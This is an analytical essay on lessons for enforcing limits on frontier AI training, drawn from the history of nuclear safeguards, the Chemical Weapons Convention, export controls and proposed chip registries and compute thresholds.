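# Enforcing limits on frontier AI: lessons from states, firms and groups that evaded arms and export controls

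## Holdouts, the rules they evaded, and what a limit on AI would forbid

Since 1945, governments have agreed to limit a few technologies they consider too dangerous to leave to anyone who can afford them. Treaties restrict nuclear and chemical weapons, and export controls restrict the materials, machines and computer chips that weapons programmes need. Most states keep to these limits, but some never accepted them, others agreed to them and secretly broke them, and some companies and private groups have evaded them. Researchers now propose limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The record of how the older limits fared against people determined to evade them can help us judge whether limits on AI would hold.

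Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found recurring objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike. It can show, for example, that a policy that worked on uranium would fail on software, before anyone copies it.

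A holdout is a state, firm or group that refuses a limit others accept, or accepts it and secretly breaks it. Five kinds recur:

- a state that never joins, such as India, which stayed outside the nuclear treaty and tested a device in 1974;
- a member that cheats, such as Iraq, which ran a covert nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War;
- a member that leaves, such as North Korea, which quit the nuclear treaty and then tested a bomb;
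- a firm that sells for profit, such as the suppliers in the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb;
- a private group with aims of its own, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that made nerve gas.

A tool that works on one of these may be useless on another. Inspectors have no right of entry in a state that never joined. A member that cheats has let inspectors in and must hide things from them. A member that leaves can throw them out and keep the equipment and knowledge it gathered while it belonged. A firm has managers, bank accounts and a home government that can prosecute it. A private group signs no treaty, so the police and intelligence services of whatever country it is in have to find it.

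### Three regimes and who checks them

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on, and all other members promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body founded in 1957, checks that members keep the second promise. It uses safeguards, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that show whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the basic agreement, each state declares which materials and facilities it will open to inspection, a weakness that nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud describes in the magazine Asterisk. About 140 states have since accepted a stricter protocol with wider access. The agency cannot punish anyone. It reports to a board of 35 states, which can pass a case to the UN Security Council,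 and only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and makes no exception for great powers. It forbids every member to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons monitors the destruction and inspects declared sites. It can also carry out a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any suspected site at another member's request.

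Export controls regulate sellers. During the Cold War, a committee called COCOM coordinated which goods Western countries would refuse to sell to the Communist bloc. Its lists covered nuclear materials, munitions and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and weapons uses), including semiconductors. COCOM had no inspectors, so each government licensed and policed its own exporters. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works in much the same way and decides by consensus, which has allowed Russia, a member, to block updates to the control lists. The United States has written its own rules for AI chips and the equipment that makes them. These rules cover dozens of countries, and chip smugglers have already tried to evade them.

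### Compute, chips, data centres and weights

A modern AI model consists of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. Training adjusts these weights until the model performs well. Engineers measure the computation this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They write the totals as powers of ten. 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation.

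Specialised chips do this arithmetic. A common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. An H100-equivalent is any hardware with that capacity. Frontier developers link thousands of such chips in data centres, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Once training ends, the weights fit in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

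A limit is easier to enforce on chips than on a file of model weights. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that non-physical assets are far harder to control than physical ones. Inspectors can count chips and visit a data centre, but they have no comparable way to confirm that nobody kept a copy of a file. Most proposals for a limit therefore try to stop the training, before there are any weights to copy.

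### A ban, and the thresholds already in law

The most detailed draft of such a limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do so safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already existed when it took effect. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could recall the weights already in circulation, and aim only to prevent large improvements to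 them.

The second half of the draft concerns hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Each government would give the treaty's technical body a register of these clusters within 120 days, listing locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find and because very few hobbyists own that much hardware. The threshold also fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore run small experiments but would take a long time to break the ban.

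The draft's most contentious provision would also restrict research into better training methods, because these methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the ban would no longer cover it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for any of this does not yet exist.

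Existing law is much milder. Under the European Union's AI Act, a training run above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the authorities, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, which adds that the threshold is under review. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as producing evidence for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Developers may legally cross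 either the European or the Californian threshold, which is consistent with the recommendation in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) to use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

| Training compute | Rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Proposal by Scher and colleagues | Advance report and approval by inspectors |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | EU AI Act, for models that can generate language | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
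| Above 10^23 FLOP | Proposal by Scher and colleagues, for further training of older models | Prohibition |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Proposal by Scher and colleagues | Prohibition |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 | Published information, incident reports; more for large firms |

The Californian law places the fewest duties on the developers that would be hardest to find. Its heavier duties, such as a published safety framework and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small group, meaning a private organisation of tens to a few hundred people with hundreds of millions of dollars or more, might have no revenue. If it kept its model to itself, it would not have to publish a transparency report, which is required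 only when a developer makes a model available to others, but it would still have to report critical incidents.

A more basic problem with the 10^26 line came to light in December 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, reported a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited better algorithms for many recent gains and said that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss strong models. Anthropic now recommends 10^25 for large developers. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, wrote that this looks like very bad news for most of the proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. It is less of a problem for the treaty proposed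 by Scher and colleagues, which sets its ban a hundred times lower than 10^26, so a model somewhat under 10^26 would still break it by a wide margin. But the disclosure does undermine the assumption that a threshold, once set, will stay in the right place.

Developers have begun to discuss limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies adopt common limits of this kind. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than compute does, but only someone with access to the model can measure it, so it is poorly suited to enforcing limits on a developer in hiding.

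### Two tests for any enforcement tool

An enforcement tool can stop a holdout by deterring the attempt or by interrupting it before it succeeds. The two effects require different tests.

Take deterrence first. Suppose a would-be evader gains B from success, loses C if caught, and faces a probability p of being caught. Staying within the rules brings zero. The expected value of cheating is then (1 − p)B − pC, which is negative when

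p > B / (B + C).

If evading a limit brings a gain of 10 and being caught brings a loss of 1, the chance of being caught has to exceed 10/11, or 91%, to deter evasion. No inspectorate is likely to manage that. If the loss is 40, the threshold drops to 10/50, or 20%, so heavy penalties can in theory make up for patchy detection. But someone who values success at 1,000 and faces the same loss of 40 will go ahead unless the chance of being caught is above 96%. People who expect superintelligence to make their organisation the richest or most powerful on earth may well value success that highly.

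The formula assumes an evader who does the calculation, judges the odds correctly and keeps nothing if caught. A sect that expects the end of the world may not do the calculation. The probability in the formula is the chance of detection over the whole project, not in a single year. If the authorities have a 10% chance of noticing in any one year, and the years are independent, their chance over five years is 41%. Their chance stays below 10% if the project takes only a few months, so an evader who works faster is less likely to be caught.

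Prevention requires detecting the project and acting against it before the evader can finish. Arms control specialists call an attempt to finish first "breakout", and Scher and colleagues apply the term to a party that tries to build superintelligence before others can stop it. Governments usually have to guess how long the evader needs, and they have guessed badly. Robichaud recalls that an American intelligence report of 1949 gave 1950 as the earliest possible date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely, but the Soviet Union tested one within months.

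On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for 16 chips, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days. The hardware would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could locate a cluster of that size. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years, or 10,000 chips about four months, and they think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000. In either case, a useful warning has to come before training starts, while the group is still buying chips and fitting out a building. This is the practical argument for a chip registry, a record of who holds each advanced AI chip and where it is, since without one, efforts to detect the group may not begin until training does.

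### The evaders nobody found and the states that never tried

We can't calculate a detection rate for the first test from the historical record, because it includes only the evaders who were eventually found, and nobody knows how many were not. Robichaud judges that "a careful cheater is likely to succeed given enough patience." Nuclear weapons tend to come to light eventually because states test them or want rivals to know about them, though Israel has kept its arsenal ambiguous since 1967. A developer that trained a forbidden model and used it quietly would have no such reason to reveal it.

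The small number of nuclear powers, by contrast, makes inspections look more effective than they were. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Nine have the bomb today. Vermeer counts dozens of states that could build or acquire one and ten that did, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. Robichaud attributes most of the difference to choice, since the great majority of governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. Kennedy's warning drew on a Pentagon study that named eight likely newcomers. Four of them, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, never built a weapon, and three of those four were allies that the United States had promised to protect.

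Enforcement may still deserve part of the credit, but no one can say how much. A government that dropped the idea of building nuclear weapons because it feared sanctions or an air strike appears in the record as one that never tried. Counting caught cheats therefore probably understates what enforcement achieved through deterrence, while crediting it with every non-nuclear state overstates the effect.

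Far more states and companies may also want a forbidden AI model than wanted nuclear weapons. Most governments saw little use for a nuclear weapon, whereas a more capable AI model has obvious commercial value to almost any company or state that could train one. Nuclear controls had to restrain only a few determined governments, so their record does not show that similar controls could restrain many companies and states.

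## Counting nuclear material and inspecting declared sites

In the oldest form of nuclear inspection, a state lists its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors compare the list with what they find. This can expose a state that removes material from a declared site, meaning one it has reported to inspectors. It works much less well against a state that builds a second site without declaring it, as Iraq did for years while passing its inspections.

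### The material balance

Safeguards begin with a declaration. The state describes each facility and reports the nuclear material in it, and the IAEA divides the facility into areas where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator records receipts and shipments. At the end of an accounting period, typically a year, it measures everything on hand and works out the balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

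Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 520 kg. It should have 80 kg left. If staff find only 77 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements themselves, because an operator who was removing material could also falsify the books. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras.

Two standards define what inspectors should be able to detect. The first is the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which the IAEA can't rule out someone making a bomb, after allowing for processing losses. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. The second is the timeliness goal, a deadline for detection based on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) says that for plutonium already separated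 from used reactor fuel, inspectors should detect a sudden loss of 8 kg within a month and a gradual one within a year.

### Measurement error at a large plant

Inspectors can count sealed fuel rods, but a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium, so they have to measure liquids and powders instead. Some of the plutonium sticks to pipes, and some goes out with the waste. The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as the expected error when such a plant compares the plutonium it measures with its records, a figure that dates from the 1970s. The Rokkasho plant in Japan was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. One per cent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

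Inspectors also have to limit false alarms, since a plant that shuts down over every discrepancy will soon learn to ignore them. Assume that the measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors must disregard any discrepancy smaller than 1.645σ. For a real loss to have a 95% chance of crossing that line, it must be larger by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore

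1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ.

For a plant of Rokkasho's size, Kuperman and colleagues put this at 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, which implies a σ of about 75 kg. On the same assumptions, a loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than if no plutonium were missing. A 6% chance of being caught deters a government only if it would lose more than 15 times as much from exposure as it would gain from success.

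More frequent balances would help, because less plutonium would pass through the plant in each period and the measurement error would be smaller. The physicist Marvin Miller showed in 1990 that a weekly inventory could reveal a sudden loss of one significant quantity. But taking inventory at a large plant takes about a week. The IAEA conceded that it could not reach its advisers' target, a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, and adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could detect. It partly compensates with seals, cameras and random visits, though cameras are of limited use among so many pipes and tanks.

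Errors of this size have occurred at real plants. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, and the IAEA could not rule out that at least one significant quantity was missing. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the sealed cabinets where plutonium dust had collected. By November 1996 it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg, which was still at least one significant quantity. At the British THORP plant in 2005, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium for eight months before the accounts showed that something was wrong. European inspectors, who have the same one-month goal as the IAEA, had not noticed either.

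The IAEA has never accused Japan of intending to divert plutonium, and the British loss resulted from a leak. These cases show how poorly material accounting works even when the operator wants accurate figures.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had been a member of the NPT since 1969. About twice a year, inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its research reactors. The fuel was there and the accounts balanced. But routine inspections covered only agreed points in the declared buildings. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in some of the buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not enter, and the government was building large enrichment plants elsewhere in the country.

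The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and allowed the IAEA to inspect anywhere in the country. That June, inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme in July, and the IAEA's board declared that Iraq had breached its safeguards agreement. Inspectors also learned that Iraq had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha, about a thousandth of the amount the accounting system was meant to detect.

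Safeguards on the declared fuel did some good, because they gave Iraq a reason to develop a separate and expensive route to a bomb. But Iraq could still divert the fuel, and after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it began a crash effort to extract weapons material from it. Inspectors found all the fuel in place that November, and the war interrupted the work before Iraq could use the fuel.

North Korea's cheating was discovered much faster. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors visited the reprocessing laboratory at Yongbyon, wiped surfaces with cloths and took samples of plutonium and waste.

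IAEA analysts could estimate when the plutonium in the samples had last been separated by measuring the ratio of americium to plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. The analysts found evidence of several separations between 1989 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only one. The plutonium also did not match the waste, which suggested that there was more plutonium somewhere.

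The declared 90 grams was about a ninetieth of a significant quantity, so a material balance could not have exposed the lie. Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing, however, and outside estimates ranged from very little to enough for a bomb or two. To settle the question, the IAEA asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two undeclared sites suspected of holding waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the treaty.

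### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA had been checking whether states' declarations were correct, and after Iraq it also needed to check whether they were complete. It began a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement.

A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture and export of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. The last requirement would have covered the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors may visit these places at short notice to check for undeclared work. They can also wipe surfaces to collect particles too small to see, as they did at Yongbyon. If a state has both agreements and the IAEA finds no sign of hidden material or activity, the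 agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

States can decline the protocol, and those that do may be the ones inspectors most want to visit. In August 2012 the IAEA reported that it could verify Iran's declared material but could not give credible assurance about undeclared material, partly because Iran was not applying the protocol. A refusal does not prove that a government is cheating. Brazil has long declined the protocol, and in 2004 it hid equipment at its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect commercial secrets, until it reached an agreement with the IAEA later that year. AI developers would have similar reasons to keep inspectors out, because their training methods are valuable to competitors.

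Kuperman and colleagues also object that the IAEA may relax its checks on a state's declared facilities once it is satisfied that the state has no hidden ones. This saves money, but it is safe only if inspectors can find every hidden facility and the state cannot send material to another country for processing. They doubt that either condition holds. A regulator that reduced data centre inspections because it trusted its chip registry would be taking the same risk.

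### A registry that misses 1% of chips

A chip registry would track AI chips much as material accounts track plutonium, and the task is easier in one respect because chips are separate items. Under the IAEA's glossary, some discrepancy is normal for bulk material, but the balance for separate items should be exactly zero. If a data centre had 10,000 chips on its books, has since received and shipped none, and can now produce only 9,990, then ten are missing and measurement error cannot explain the difference.

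Production is also highly concentrated. One company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Ownership is less concentrated, but Epoch AI calculates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A registry could start with factory records and the largest owners, and cover most of the stock before dealing with small buyers.

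Registering most of the stock would not be enough, though. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, puts world capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, so a registry that captured 99% would miss 202,000. By Epoch AI's count, the world's largest AI data centre had about that capacity in February 2025. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the missing chips could together perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days. If they were instead split into 202 clusters of 1,000, each cluster could break the proposed ban within two weeks.

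A small group would need far less. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, a group with $300 million could buy roughly 9,600 of them, or 0.05% of the world total. The 1% gap is large enough to include the chips of 20 such groups. To be sure that no cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents was missing, the registry would have to account for 99.995% of capacity.

Nobody outside the industry could check the total that closely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, disclosures and press reports, and for most of its estimates, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom. That range is too wide to reveal a 1% gap. The registry would have to use serial numbers from the manufacturers and record a named owner for each chip at every sale.

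A chip registry would also have to track chips that are not running yet. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. The other 4 million or so, which would include chips in transit, in warehouses or awaiting installation, are 20 times the 1% gap. A registry that recorded chips only when a data centre switched them on would omit them.

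The stock of AI chips is growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the growth from March was steady, the total reached about 38 million by the end of November 2026, and 1% of it was about 380,000. Chips sold before a registry began would still need tracing, because a forbidden training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the total, and better algorithms keep reducing that number. Growth does help, since after three years at the same rate all the chips in use today would make up about 6% of world capacity.

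### Checks on what declared chips are doing

A complete registry would show where the chips are, but not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The second task calls for checks inside the data centre. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips by how close each is to use. Five of them correspond most closely to nuclear safeguards:

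| Check | Readiness according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Usable now | Labour-intensive, not continuous |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering, no new science | Secure identification of each chip needs more research |
| Classifying workloads from power and network use | Usable now if the operator cooperates | No systematic tests against deliberate evasion |
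| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs research and development | Methods unproven at full scale |

Inspectors could therefore start counting chips almost at once. They would need to test that the machines work and match their serial numbers, since some chip smugglers have shown inspectors fake servers. Ansari also considers software checks on a chip's location feasible in the near term. The chip would answer a coded message from a server at a known place, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the farthest away the chip could be. One estimate is that a network of these servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

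It is harder to tell what the chips are computing. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. If the error rate were the same for lawful and unlawful jobs, the software would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 lawful jobs, and inspectors would face the same problem of false alarms as at a reprocessing plant. The 95% figure also does not measure how well the software would work against an operator trying to hide its activity.

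Ansari finds that the checks a treaty would need most are the least developed. Leading manufacturers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own operations, and it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner determined to cheat could tamper with them. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as an IAEA seal does, instead of trying to make tampering impossible.

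Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025). They conclude that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. One of their schemes would combine special-purpose monitoring hardware inside data centres with a separate data centre, checked by all sides, where they could analyse the evidence without exposing each other's secrets. Both the hardware and the separate data centre still have to be built.

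The 2026 proposal *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such a scheme might work. Devices on the network cables capture evidence of the work passing between servers. The operator keeps this evidence but gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if the operator changed the record. Later, the inspector picks some records at random. The operator loads them into a secure computer, which repeats the calculations and releases only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

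A small random sample of the records can be enough to detect a forbidden run. If 1% of the records came from such a run, an inspector who checked 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Unlike the plutonium balance, this check does not get weaker as the site gets bigger, because 300 samples detect a 1% share as well among a million records as among 100,000. The check depends on the devices recording all the work and on the inspector being able to recognise a forbidden calculation.

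These methods are still being researched. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Topics included repeating calculations, physical sensors and cryptographic proofs, and how to make them work under real conditions.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

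Like plutonium, chips are hard to make, but they are easier to count and far more widespread. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 nuclear fuel-cycle plants operating worldwide. By comparison, 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be enough for more than a million clusters of 16, the registration threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. Large companies keep most chips at much larger sites, so inspectors could cover most of the capacity with a manageable number of visits, but they would spend most of their time on the small clusters.

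Inspectors can learn much less about past activity from a chip than from plutonium. North Korea had finished separating its plutonium before IAEA inspectors arrived at Yongbyon, but the material still contained evidence of when that happened. A chip gives off no radiation, and swipe samples from its surface can't show what it computed. Unless someone installed recording equipment before a training run began, there may be no physical evidence to contradict the owner's account. AI inspectors who arrived after the run would depend on files and witnesses.

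It would also need to work faster. The IAEA's one-month goal makes sense because a state needs time to turn plutonium into a weapon. The equivalent period for AI depends on the number of chips. With about 130 H100s, a state could break the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues within 90 days, which is the time between updates of their register. If the chips went missing soon after an update, the next update would come too late to stop a cluster of that size or larger, so the draft has to rely on continuous monitoring at the declared sites for those clusters.

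If inspectors find missing plutonium, they can end the danger from it by putting it back under seal. Shutting down a data centre that has trained a forbidden model may not end the danger from the model, because a copy of the weights may already be elsewhere.

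## Short-notice inspections and the chemical weapons treaty

North Korea refused the special inspection that the IAEA requested in 1993. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature that January, gives inspectors a stronger right of access, because a government may not refuse a challenge inspection requested by another member, even at a site it has never declared. No member is publicly known to have requested one.

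### Declarations, routine visits and challenge inspections

A state that joins the treaty has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. It must also declare civilian factories that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists, since many of these chemicals are dual-use goods. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compare the declarations with what they find. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. In those 17 years, inspectors visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, or about 40%. These are cooperative visits to confirm what a member has reported, so they share the main weakness of the IAEA's visits to Iraq.

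The challenge inspection is for everything else. The member that requests it names a site and explains its suspicion. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Otherwise the team has to arrive "in the minimum time possible", in the words of the treaty's inspection annex, which FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces. The annex also sets these limits:

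| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| OPCW tells the government which site the team will visit | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| Government starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of landing |
| Team reaches the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of landing |
| Team gets inside | Within 108 hours of landing |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after it begins, unless the government agrees to more |

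A government that uses all the time it is allowed can therefore keep inspectors outside for five days after it learns where they are going. During that time the inspectors can photograph and log the traffic at the exits. Five days is long enough to remove papers, but much too short to dismantle a factory and clean every trace of nerve agent from it.

Once the team is inside, rules called managed access protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The government may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it closes off part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way.

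The United States has weakened these rules at home. Its 1998 law implementing the treaty allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The treaty contains neither exception, and any other member could adopt the same ones.

### Why nobody has asked for one

In August 2001, the OPCW announced that it had completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States. During the treaty's first five years, Washington repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but never asked for an inspection.

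One explanation is political. A request is a formal accusation of breaking the treaty, and a government can first raise its doubts privately or ask the council to seek an explanation. Another is the fear that inspectors will find nothing. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site is illegal, and that inspectors would find proof at an illegal site half the time. The chance that they find proof is then only 35%, and otherwise the government's opponent gets a clean report. The request would also reveal which site the government's intelligence services had been watching. The third explanation is the fear of retaliation, because a government that demands entry to a rival's laboratories can expect the rival to demand entry to its own.

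Governments seldom explain why they did not act, so the record doesn't show which of these reasons matters most. Fear of retaliation is unlikely to be the only one, because many members with no secret laboratories or large chemical industry to protect have not requested an inspection either. However, few of those members have the intelligence services to support an accusation.

The right may still deter some cheating. But a government planning a secret programme today can see that its rivals have not used the right in 29 years, and may reasonably expect that to continue.

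### Syria's declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then negotiated a deal with Russia under which Bashar al-Assad's government would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty on 14 September. It declared a stockpile of 1,300 tons at 26 locations, according to SOFX's *Syria recovers sarin components and undeclared munitions from three Assad-era sites* (2026).

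The elimination of Syria's declared chemical weapons programme went well for a country at war. The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Since 2014 the OPCW has reported 26 issues with Syria's declaration, and by May 2026 it had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The council's 2013 decision on Syria allowed inspectors to visit any site that another member identified as part of the chemical weapons programme, unless the OPCW's head considered the visit unwarranted. This gave inspectors much of the power of a challenge inspection without the formal accusation,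 but they still did not get a declaration they could trust.

The attacks continued. In 2017 government forces used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun, and in April 2018 they used chlorine in Douma. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian air force responsible for three other attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. In July 2020 the council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights.

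The United States responded to both Khan Shaykhun and Douma with air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have asked for a challenge inspection in 2018 instead. The coalition's targets that year included a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had seen no banned activity when they visited in November 2017. That visit supports the case for checking before bombing, but it also suggests that a further inspection might have settled little, because the coalition had already decided not to believe a clean result.

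### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors to look for what the old one had hidden. Besides the 26 locations that Syria had declared, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that may have been part of the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026, 14 months after they began, its teams had visited more than 20 locations. At that rate they would need until about 2032 to visit the rest.

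The early visits produced fragmentary evidence. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after someone reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In May 2026, a team searching undeclared sites found dozens of bombs and rockets. Syria's envoy to the OPCW said the team found more than 70, along with raw ingredients for sarin, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026).

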